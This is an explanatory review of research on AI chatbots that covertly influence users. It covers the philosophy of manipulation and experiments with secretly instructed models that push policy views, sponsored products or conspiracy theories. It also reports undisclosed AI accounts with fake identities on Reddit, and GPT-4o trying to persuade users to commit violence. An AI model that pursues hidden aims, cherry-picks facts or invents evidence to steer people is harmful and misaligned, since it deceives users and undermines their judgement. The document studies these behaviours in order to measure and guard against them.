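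*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that comes close to testing a hidden aim on its own. In one condition, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a secret goal, such as winning support for a policy, but was told not to deceive anyone. Another AI checked its replies on policy for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and false urgency, and found at least one in 8.8% of them. When the prompt told the model to use such cues, it found at least one in 30.3%. Most replies in the first condition therefore pursued a hidden aim without any of the eight cues, though these don't include leaving out inconvenient facts.

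The method can be hidden too. A hospital chatbot might openly recommend an operation and say, truthfully, that 90% of patients survive it. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when told this than when told that 10% die, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026). The patient knows who is speaking and what it recommends, but probably doesn't notice the wording's influence.

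### Deception, coercion and nudging

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief. Coercion means leaving someone no acceptable alternative, usually through a threat. Nudging means arranging a choice so that people tend to pick one option, without removing the others, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level. Manipulation overlaps with deception and, on some views, with nudging.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) notes that researchers commonly sort influence by how aware of it the target is and how much choice it leaves them. A blackmailer's threat is completely visible but leaves the target little choice. Someone who is lied to can still choose, but they base the choice on false information.

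A deliberate choice can be manipulative even when some choice is unavoidable. Defenders of nudges deny this, arguing for example that a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so choosing which food can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man on a crowded train, where some bumping is inevitable, who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing doors. Likewise, a chatbot has to mention some option first, but that doesn't excuse an operator who makes it the one that pays the most commission.

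### Four accounts of manipulation

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) rejects the view, held by many philosophers, that manipulation "necessarily either bypasses or subverts the rational capacities" of its target. Subliminal advertising would fit that view if it worked as people imagine. Gorin's counterexample is Jacques, who believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit, presents him with the best arguments against God's existence, intending that Jacques will take his own life, which he does. Gorin thinks James has manipulated Jacques, even though James exploits no bias and leaves him free to reflect. Someone could defend the view by calling James a wicked persuader rather than a manipulator, but they would then have to accept that a person can do something terrible to another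 by argument alone without manipulating them.

Another account makes secrecy the essence of manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whom the Encyclopedia quotes, write that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* gives a counterexample. Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and her father says all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels, though she may know exactly what he is doing. Most people would call her father's behavior manipulative, although a defender of the secrecy account could say that Janice merely gave in to a bad reason.

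On the trickery account, manipulation leads people into a mistake, though not necessarily a false belief. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, which Barnhill quotes, manipulation is "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate" the norms that govern them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most. By this standard, Janice's father manipulates her if her guilt is undeserved. The account doesn't easily cover a teenager who nags for a phone until a parent gives in, because the parent has no false belief or misplaced emotion, only a strong wish for quiet.

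Most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that some manipulation works by pressure that falls short of coercion. Nagging is easy to explain this way. Faden, Beauchamp and King gave the example of a doctor who lets a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the doctor, which makes refusal "awkward and difficult". But manipulation can also work without pressure, as when Shakespeare's Iago drops a handkerchief where it will arouse Othello's suspicion.

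Combining the accounts to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain what they have in common. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen conclude that no definition will capture every case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. When judging a chatbot, it is probably more useful to ask which troubling feature is present, such as a falsehood, a hidden aim or undeserved guilt, than to decide whether it counts as manipulation.

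Several of these accounts also assume that a manipulator has intentions, which are hard to establish for a language model. Michael Klenk's account avoids this problem by treating manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which a method of influence is used without regard for whether it shows people real reasons. The reward model in the levers study fits this description well, since the quality of the reasons counted only if it helped to change opinions. On Klenk's view, such a system could manipulate people without anyone planning it.

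### Harm from the process and harm from the result

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind and several universities, turns these ideas into something developers can check. It divides AI persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves. This definition applies to a model's outputs, whether or not the model intends to manipulate.

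The framework also separates two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to someone's control over their own decision, whatever they decide. Outcome harm is any harm that follows from the decision. Rational persuasion does no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm, for instance if sound advice about diet leads someone into an eating disorder. Manipulation always does some process harm, even when the person ends up better off. The EU's legal definition is narrower because it also requires actual or likely significant harm.

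Researchers have to measure covert influence and persuasion separately. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) applied four existing automated methods for assessing manipulation or persuasion to 1,035 conversations between people and GPT-4o. Scores for manipulative or dishonest tactics barely correlated with how far people's beliefs moved. A chatbot can therefore use such tactics without persuading anyone, and it can change people's beliefs even when these methods detect none.

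El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Because a single conversation can contain both, it makes more sense to judge each tactic than to label the whole conversation.

### Four test cases

| Case | Source | Aim | Method |
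|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot invents a test result to sell a mattress | Open | Open | Hidden |
| A bank's assistant gives only the true facts that favour the bank's own fund | Open | Hidden | Hidden |
| A recipe assistant has secret instructions to promote meat-free meals for the climate | Open | Hidden | Open |
| A fitness chatbot urges a user to exercise, at the user's request | Open | Open | Depends on the chatbot |

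The mattress case is the easiest to judge. The shop has disclosed that the seller is an AI designed to make sales, but that disclosure doesn't correct the invented result. The chatbot has misrepresented information, so it does process harm even if the customer sleeps well on the mattress.

The bank's assistant never says anything false. It lists the fund's advantages but doesn't mention that a rival sells an almost identical fund at half the price. El-Sayed and colleagues call this cherry-picking and rank it below deception, among tactics with an intermediate risk of harm. That seems too lenient here. A customer who asks for advice will assume the assistant has mentioned anything important, and will come away believing this is the best fund available, just as if the assistant had lied. The same facts in a labelled advertisement would be less troubling, because people expect advertisements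 to leave things out.

Suppose the recipe assistant suggests lentils and gives honest reasons, such as cost and taste, but hides why it keeps suggesting them. The 2024 definition doesn't clearly condemn this, since the assistant exploits no bias and states no falsehood. But Akbulut and colleagues updated the framework in 2026 and wrote that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals, a standard the assistant fails. The good cause bears mainly on whether the secrecy is justified. If manipulation were wrong only when it did harm, manipulating people for their own good could never be wrong, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says most people find implausible. A more common view is that manipulation always counts against an act but can be outweighed. This excuses an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, but not the recipe company, which could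 simply tell users that it favours meat-free meals.

Someone who asks a chatbot to talk them into exercising has agreed to the aim, but not to every method. If they said "nag me every evening", they have accepted some pressure, and nagging hardly wrongs them as long as they can call it off. Inventing a heart risk would wrong them, because they wanted help to act on their own judgement and a made-up danger corrupts that judgement.

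### Whether a hidden aim wrongs people who hear only the truth

The recipe and bank cases both raise the question of whether hiding an aim is wrong in itself. The argument that it is runs as follows:

1. People adjust how closely they scrutinize a speaker to what they think the speaker wants.
2. Hiding the aim removes that adjustment.
3. Removing it fails to respect their judgement.

If all three premises hold, a hidden aim wrongs people even when every statement they hear is true.

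Premise 1 is plausible for many people, but how much they adjust is uncertain. The behaviour it describes is familiar from buying a used car, but people may rarely behave this way with text on a screen. In the student-athlete experiment, for example, the AI and human-expert labels made no difference. If people ignore what they learn about a speaker, hiding it does them little harm. But those labels revealed who had written the message, not what the writer wanted. Lu and colleagues' participants thought ChatGPT was less intent on persuading them and were also more receptive to it. This fits the premise, although it doesn't prove that their view of ChatGPT's intent made them more receptive.

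One objection to premise 2 is that a sensible customer already suspects a bank's assistant of favouring the bank, and that an argument is as good or bad whoever makes it. But general suspicion doesn't tell the customer what to look for. They could check every statement the assistant made and find nothing wrong, because the problem is what it left out. Knowing that the assistant is there to sell the bank's own fund would prompt them to ask about other funds. Distrusting everything it says equally would mean rejecting honest advice too. Similarly, if Jacques had known about the inheritance, James's arguments would have been no weaker, but Jacques would have had a reason to look for the replies James left out.

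Premise 3 is the most contested. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation doesn't take away a person's choice, and that much everyday concealment is benign or even valuable, especially in romance. A friend who invites two single people to dinner without mentioning the hope that they will get on hides an aim but wrongs nobody. One reply is Massimo Renzo's claim that manipulators exploit people's ability to reason for the manipulators' own ends. The bank's customer makes the final choice, but the bank has decided which considerations the customer will weigh and concealed the fact that would have let them correct for that influence.

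This reply works for the bank but not for the dinner party, so the argument supports a narrower conclusion. Hiding an aim wrongs someone when they rely on the speaker for impartial help and would weigh what they hear differently if they knew the aim. Sophie Gibert would object that the wrong then lies in violating a separate right, such as a customer's right to honest advice, and not in manipulation itself, but the bank has wronged its customer even if she is correct.

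Many chatbots meet both conditions. People ask them for help with money, health and relationships, and usually cannot see the system prompt.

### Whether moral framing makes a message manipulative

Appealing to duty is not inherently more manipulative than appealing to outcomes. Barnhill pairs Janice's cancelled holiday with a second story, in which she has embezzled money from her employer. Her father again spends the weekend making her feel guilty, this time by telling her that she did wrong and should return the money. She returns it, and Barnhill doesn't count this as manipulation. Her father is equally persistent and appeals to the same emotion in both stories, but Janice has good reason to feel guilty only about the embezzlement.

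Whether an appeal to fear or guilt is manipulative depends on whether the situation warrants the feeling. Telling a driver that texting at the wheel could kill someone is frightening but true, while inflating a charity's figures to make a donation seem more urgent is manipulative. Counts of emotional cues are hard to interpret for this reason. The list that Akbulut and colleagues used, for example, includes both guilt and fear.

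Moral reframing raises a different problem, because the speaker may not share the audience's values. Gorin describes a politician who quotes Scripture to win religious voters while privately doubting all of it. The voters reason sensibly from what they hear, but Gorin finds it plausible that the politician has manipulated them, since they support him partly because he seems to be one of them. The political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for ideal persuasion would rule this out, because they prohibit appeals to reasons that the persuader doesn't accept.

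It is unclear whether a language model accepts any reasons, so applying Dowding's rule strictly might forbid it from making any moral argument. A more workable standard is that the reason should be a real one for the listener, and that the chatbot shouldn't pretend to share the listener's convictions. Under this standard, a chatbot could tell a churchgoer that many Christians see protecting rivers as care for God's creation, but it couldn't claim to have prayed about the issue.

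## What experiments and real cases show about covert influence

The argument for alarm about covert AI influence is that a chatbot's owner could shift a whole public's opinions without anyone noticing. A single conversation with a chatbot can change people's opinions, hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and whoever owns one can secretly instruct it to take a side.

The petition and election experiments support the first premise. On the second, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of weekly ChatGPT users at about 900 million. But few of their conversations are likely to be political. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026,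 weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every 20 weeks. Users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01% of conversations, while politics, public policy and social issues in the broadest sense came up in 5.75%.

A small edit to hidden instructions can evidently redirect a chatbot that millions of people use. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. But users noticed almost at once, because the claims had nothing to do with their questions. Nobody seems to have measured whether the episode changed any opinions.

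The conclusion can be false even if all three premises are true, because a secretly instructed chatbot also needs an opportunity to persuade people. In survey experiments, researchers create that opportunity by choosing the topic and paying people to discuss it.

### Eight weeks with a secretly instructed chatbot

Velez and colleagues tested what happens when users choose the topics. They built their own chatbot service, with web search and voice, and emailed invitations to almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled. After four weeks of getting people used to the service, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

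- **Hidden arguments (1,422 people):** For eight weeks, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's own view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.
- **Control (1,106 people):** The chatbot had no such instructions.
- **One overt conversation (632 people):** The chatbot had no such instructions for eight weeks, but the final survey included a single, openly persuasive chat about basic income.

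The researchers secretly instructed the model to wait until a conversation touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or automation, and then "weave in one or two sentences" of argument, at most once per conversation. They chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is easy to bring up. They paid every participant $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One overt conversation |
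|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (could be chance) | 21 |

The hidden arguments had a barely statistically significant effect (p = 0.025 in the planned one-sided test). None of the seven weekly surveys, which used one of the three attitude questions, showed a clear effect.

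The chatbot had far fewer chances to bring up basic income than the researchers had expected. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen the topic mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had been in at least one conversation that mentioned basic income.

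### Why exposure alone doesn't explain the gap

If 40% of people never received the message, the average effect understates how much it moved the others. Dividing by the share who encountered it gives a rough correction:

0.034 ÷ 0.60 = 0.057

This assumes that the secret instructions had no effect on people who never had a conversation about basic income, which is reasonable because the chatbot gave them no argument. But the 60% includes conversations in which the model mentioned basic income without arguing its assigned side. Velez and colleagues counted only conversations in which it did argue that side. The instructions raised the share of people who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 per recipient.

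Both figures are less than a fifth of the 0.36 from the overt conversation. If the hidden arguments had been as persuasive as that conversation, reaching 51% of people should have produced an average effect of about 0.36 × 0.51 = 0.18, more than five times the effect the researchers found.

The hidden message was also weak. In a typical conversation where it appeared, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words within a discussion of another topic, compared with 212 words in the overt chat. The number of facts strongly predicted persuasion in the levers study, so such a brief aside was unlikely to change people's views much.

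Timing accounts for some of the rest. People rated basic income minutes after the overt chat, but often days or weeks after a hidden argument. Among the 24% whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the day before the final survey, the effect per recipient was about 0.14. This is only suggestive, because these people selected themselves by what they chose to talk about. But if the overt effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the levers study, it would fall to about 0.14 after a month. The tenfold gap therefore probably exaggerates the difference in lasting effect. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later that could have tested this, but they cancelled it because the first effect was small.

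Velez and colleagues also report that more exposure did not produce more persuasion. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. This is weak evidence because the study was too small to detect the effect of about one extra conversation. An average of about 1.2 persuasive conversations produced a shift of 0.034, so if the effect grew in proportion to the number of conversations, the extra 1.09 would add only about 0.03.

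### A hidden slant on an assigned topic

A test on the same platform in July 2026, before the basic income experiment began, suggests that secrecy wasn't the main obstacle. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had randomly given one of two secret instructions. One told it to argue that social media is good for mental health without ever disclosing its lean, and the other told it to give a balanced account.

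The slanted version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the hidden arguments on basic income. The effect fell to 0.101 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine, and the last figure could be due to chance. The chatbot hid its aim in both experiments, but the conversation was certain to be about the right subject only in this one. The comparison isn't exact, because the topics differ and the social media test used a balanced chatbot as its control. The researchers also had not preregistered that test.

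### The cost of being noticed

Hidden arguments can also make people suspicious. People in the hidden-arguments group were more likely than the control group to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (0.12). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (both 0.11), although they had used it about as much and trusted it no less.

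After the overt conversation, people's sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them rose by 1.55 standard deviations. With both overt and hidden arguments, suspicion rose about four times as much as opinion moved. The estimate for the hidden arguments is too imprecise to rely on the exact ratio, but there is no sign that secrecy gave the chatbot more influence for each unit of suspicion. Suspicion can also weaken persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when they saw it as politically biased.

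Ordinary users might be less alert than these participants, who knew they were in a study and that they might encounter persuasive material.

### Moral judgements in a 53-person study

Teng and colleagues report a much larger effect on moral judgements. They recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, who rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. Participants then discussed four such scenarios with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and had neutral conversations with another chatbot for four others. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's first rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below.

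| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues say the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but that increase could easily be due to chance. Effects on how much punishment people wanted were inconsistent.

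The results could also reflect regression to the mean, in which ratings that are unusually high or low partly by chance tend to be closer to the middle the next time. The persuasive chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so regression would look like persuasion. The average change in the neutral scenarios, shown above, can't rule this out, because high ratings drifting down and low ones drifting up would cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses excluded regression to the mean. Choosing the direction of the argument at random would have been a simpler solution.

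The small sample also makes the estimated size of the effect unreliable. With 26 people, a change has to be about 0.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so a smaller real effect would have reached significance only if chance had inflated it.

The evidence that participants did not notice the chatbot's aim is indirect. Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the influence because they rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. But people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it. Velez and colleagues asked people directly whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and found that even a sentence or two of hidden argument had a detectable effect on their answers.

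### Slanted writing assistants

An AI system can influence people's opinions without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. Those people were more likely to favour that side, both in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

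*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a newer pair of experiments with 2,582 participants (described in Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in education. For one group, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which the writer could accept by pressing tab. On a five-point scale, this group's opinions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing than those of people who wrote alone. That effect is about as large as the effect of the overt conversation about basic income.

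Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less, so information alone doesn't explain the result. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Self-selection can't easily explain their shift, because people who reject arguments for testing are, if anything, more likely to dislike testing already.

The second experiment used GPT-4 and four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking, and measured people's opinions weeks beforehand. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. Most people who saw the slanted suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and denied that the assistant had influenced them. Warning people about the bias before they wrote, or telling them about it afterwards, made no difference.

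*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might happen. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. A teacher might think that tests expose failing schools but also make lessons duller. If the assistant suggests only the first point, as the bank's assistant mentions only its own fund's advantages, her essay will favour testing even though she has never accepted a claim she disbelieves. *Reactive Writers* was not designed to establish causes, so this explanation still needs an experimental test.

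Researchers observed these effects in people they had asked to write about a political issue, and the 2026 experiments measured only short-term changes. An assistant that completes emails about meetings would rarely have the same opportunity to influence political views. But a writing tool doesn't need to steer the conversation, because its suggestions can influence users once they start writing about the issue.

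### Hidden advertising

A shopping chatbot doesn't have to create an opportunity to recommend a product, because the customer already wants a recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular ebook readers chose a book to receive from a catalogue in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. Some people used a search engine, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

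| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

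The detection score averages, across participants, the share of the books each person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero. When the chatbot promoted books without taking special care to hide it, only 22% of people reported any bias, but they were usually right about which books it had favoured.

Hiding the aim reduced the influence here too, by roughly half. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Open promotion added about 41 points to that rate, and concealed promotion added about 21. Concealed promotion still influenced choices far more than promotion in a search engine, which had no clear effect.

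The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which could be chance. The standard errors imply an interval from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one, so labels might help somewhat but don't solve the problem.

The participants had little at stake. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, about two-thirds took the dollar, regardless of how they had shopped. People who care so little about a choice are presumably easy to steer, so the result may not apply to bigger decisions, such as choosing a mortgage. After learning which books were sponsored, another 5% or so of those who had talked with a persuasive chatbot gave up their book, compared with about 1% of those who had used the search engine.

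Advertising gives companies a commercial reason to influence users covertly. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google extended advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025, and that OpenAI began piloting adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. Adverts that users can recognise are not covert influence, and these don't show that either company secretly biases its recommendations. But in an earlier test of 23 models, which *Just Ask for a Table* set out to reproduce, most models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much when the operator gently nudged them to. Users can largely prevent this by adding a short request to their prompt. The most effective request tested cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open models, but users have to suspect a bias before they would try it.

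### Undisclosed accounts and influence operations

In the best-known covert test outside a survey, University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Over about four months in late 2024 and early 2025, the accounts posted more than 1,000 comments. Some accounts claimed false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Users did not know they were arguing with AI or taking part in research.

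A draft paper reported that the AI comments on r/changemyview won "deltas", which posters award to comments that change their view, three to six times as often as human comments. After an outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. The result suggests that AI can persuade people in a public forum under a false identity. But posters on r/changemyview have asked for counterarguments, so they are unusually willing to listen to them. A delta also shows only that someone said their view had changed at the time, not whether the change lasted.

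State propagandists use AI too. DiResta (2026) reports in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used it to produce articles. These cases show that AI helps propagandists produce more material, but DiResta considers it an open question whether such campaigns change public opinion.

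The available evidence suggests that covert influence operations using AI have had limited reach. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on the six-level Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation has spread. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

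An influence operation might reach more people if an ordinary chatbot repeats its claims. In October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated some of its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Anyone who asked about the story could then hear it from a source they trusted, though neither company had tried to influence them. The covert influence came from the video's maker, which researchers have linked to Russia.

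Researchers at Clemson University tracked how fabricated stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 spread through social media and into Google searches. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, describe such campaigns as trying to change what people talk about more than what they believe. An attitude survey could miss that effect.

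### Whether AI persuasion is missing outside studies

Tadepalli argues that the success of AI persuasion in experiments hasn't carried over to the real world, and uses the 2026 midterms as the main test. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. Some campaigns used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. In one of these campaigns, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

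The canvassing figures are the strongest part of this case, and they fit the view that getting attention is the hard part of persuasion. Out of 100,000 voters, the campaign would have heard from 1,700, and even if the chatbot had won over a tenth of them, it would have gained only 170 votes. But a method with a low response rate can still be useful if it is cheap. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that chatbots would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional methods.

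The election results are much weaker evidence. An advert made with AI is still an advert, so its failure is little evidence of whether AI can persuade people in conversation. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the adverts. A four-point polling error would also hide an effect as small as the one-point shift in the basic income experiment, though a shift of that size could still decide a close race.

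Reports on influence operations have a different weakness, since they cover only the operations somebody caught. Clumsy ones are easier to catch, as Grok's outbursts were, so the known cases probably understate what a careful operator could do. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that AI is out-persuading professionals in the real world, but stresses that persuasive ability is hard to measure, especially when it includes building relationships and capturing attention.

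Even so, a large hidden campaign may eventually leave evidence. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it. In their experiment, the secretly instructed chatbot mentioned basic income in about 11% of the conversations that offered an opening. An auditor who asked it 100 suitable questions about jobs and taxes would expect about 11 mentions, far more than an unmodified chatbot would produce. But the auditor would first have to guess that basic income was the subject to test.

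The best estimate is that secret instructions to a general-purpose chatbot have small effects on political opinion, mainly because people rarely give the chatbot a chance to persuade them. This estimate rests on one experiment with a deliberately restrained chatbot and a single issue. A company that trained its model to persuade, or slanted the sources the model searched, might have a larger effect. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon also thinks AI is unlikely to change election results much in the near future, and worries more about a gradual loss of trust in institutions.

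Covert influence is more likely to work unnoticed in product recommendations. Customers ask for the advice themselves, and no poll or election result would reveal that a chatbot had sent them to the wrong product. Salvi and colleagues note that such a system is difficult to audit without access to its objectives and logs, which normally only the company has.

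## Safeguards built into models and products

Protection against covert influence depends largely on the companies that build models and products, and on tools that help people while they chat. Each safeguard leaves gaps. For example, one that stops false claims may not stop an AI system from pursuing a hidden aim.

### Making models tell the truth

The obvious safeguard against false content is to instruct or train a model to make only accurate claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a model that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. The prompt allowed the model to invent evidence in every experiment except the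 third.

| Experiment | Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | GPT-4o instructed to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference, since the standard model complied with requests to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Debunking produced more very large changes in belief, however. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory shifted by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

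The accuracy instruction cut the effect of promotion by more than 60% and left debunking almost unchanged. The share of false claims in the case for the theory fell from 23% to 6%. In about 15% of conversations the model didn't make the case at all, and often ended up arguing against the theory, so belief fell by 14.4 points. If it had stayed as persuasive as before in the other 85%, the average effect would have been:

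0.852 × 11.9 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 8.0

Roughly half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6 came from the model's failure to cooperate, and the rest from weaker arguments. The second and third experiments recruited different people, with average ages of 59 and 48, so the comparison between them isn't randomised. But debunking worked about equally well in both, which suggests that the difference in samples doesn't explain the drop.

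GPT-5.2, the other model in the fourth experiment, resisted promoting the theory even without an accuracy instruction. It promoted the theory in only 21% of the conversations where its prompt told it to. It refused in 16% and argued against the theory in most of the others, so belief in it fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently build this resistance into a model, which matters because an operator who wants to mislead people won't put an accuracy rule in the prompt. Building it in may take sustained effort, since changes that make models more persuasive tend to make them less accurate.

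The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the chat. Debunking lowered the proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory by 24 percentage points. Promotion by Claude or Grok raised it by about 9 points, which could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, though nobody in the experiment posted anything.

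Correcting false claims afterwards also worked. In the first experiment, a second chatbot rebutted them, and belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. But the second chatbot had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions, and it spoke to people minutes after the deception. Outside a study, someone would have to discover the false claims and then find the people who had heard them.

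### Why accurate claims can still mislead

A chatbot can mislead people through its choice of claims even if a rule requires each claim to be accurate. For example, a chatbot promoting the theory that aircraft trails are secret chemical spraying could say that the US Army secretly sprayed chemicals over American cities in the 1950s, and that scientists have proposed cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Both statements are accurate, but neither is evidence that the trails behind airliners contain anything unusual.

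Costello and colleagues found signs of this. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations in each of the first three experiments, promotion raised belief by 5 to 12 points.

The problem is greater for policy questions, where both sides usually have plenty of true facts. A chatbot can present only the case for legal kidney sales without breaking an accuracy rule. Preventing that would require a rule about balance, which is harder to check because someone has to decide which missing facts matter.

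### Refusing to persuade people of harmful things

Refusal is meant to stop dangerous persuasion before it starts. Researchers can't ethically test whether a chatbot would talk real people into violence, so Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, measured whether models would try. Their test works like this:

1. The model under test receives an instruction to convince a user of one of 600 statements, ranging from harmless opinions to calls for extreme violence.
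2. A second model plays a user who disagrees.
3. A third model judges whether each reply attempts to persuade, and a fourth checks for refusals.

The judge's verdicts matched those of human reviewers 84% of the time.

In 2025, GPT-4o's safeguards were much better at preventing direct help with extremely harmful acts than at preventing attempts to persuade someone to commit them. The model refused all 100 requests for direct help, but tried to persuade a user to commit such acts in 59 of 100 cases.

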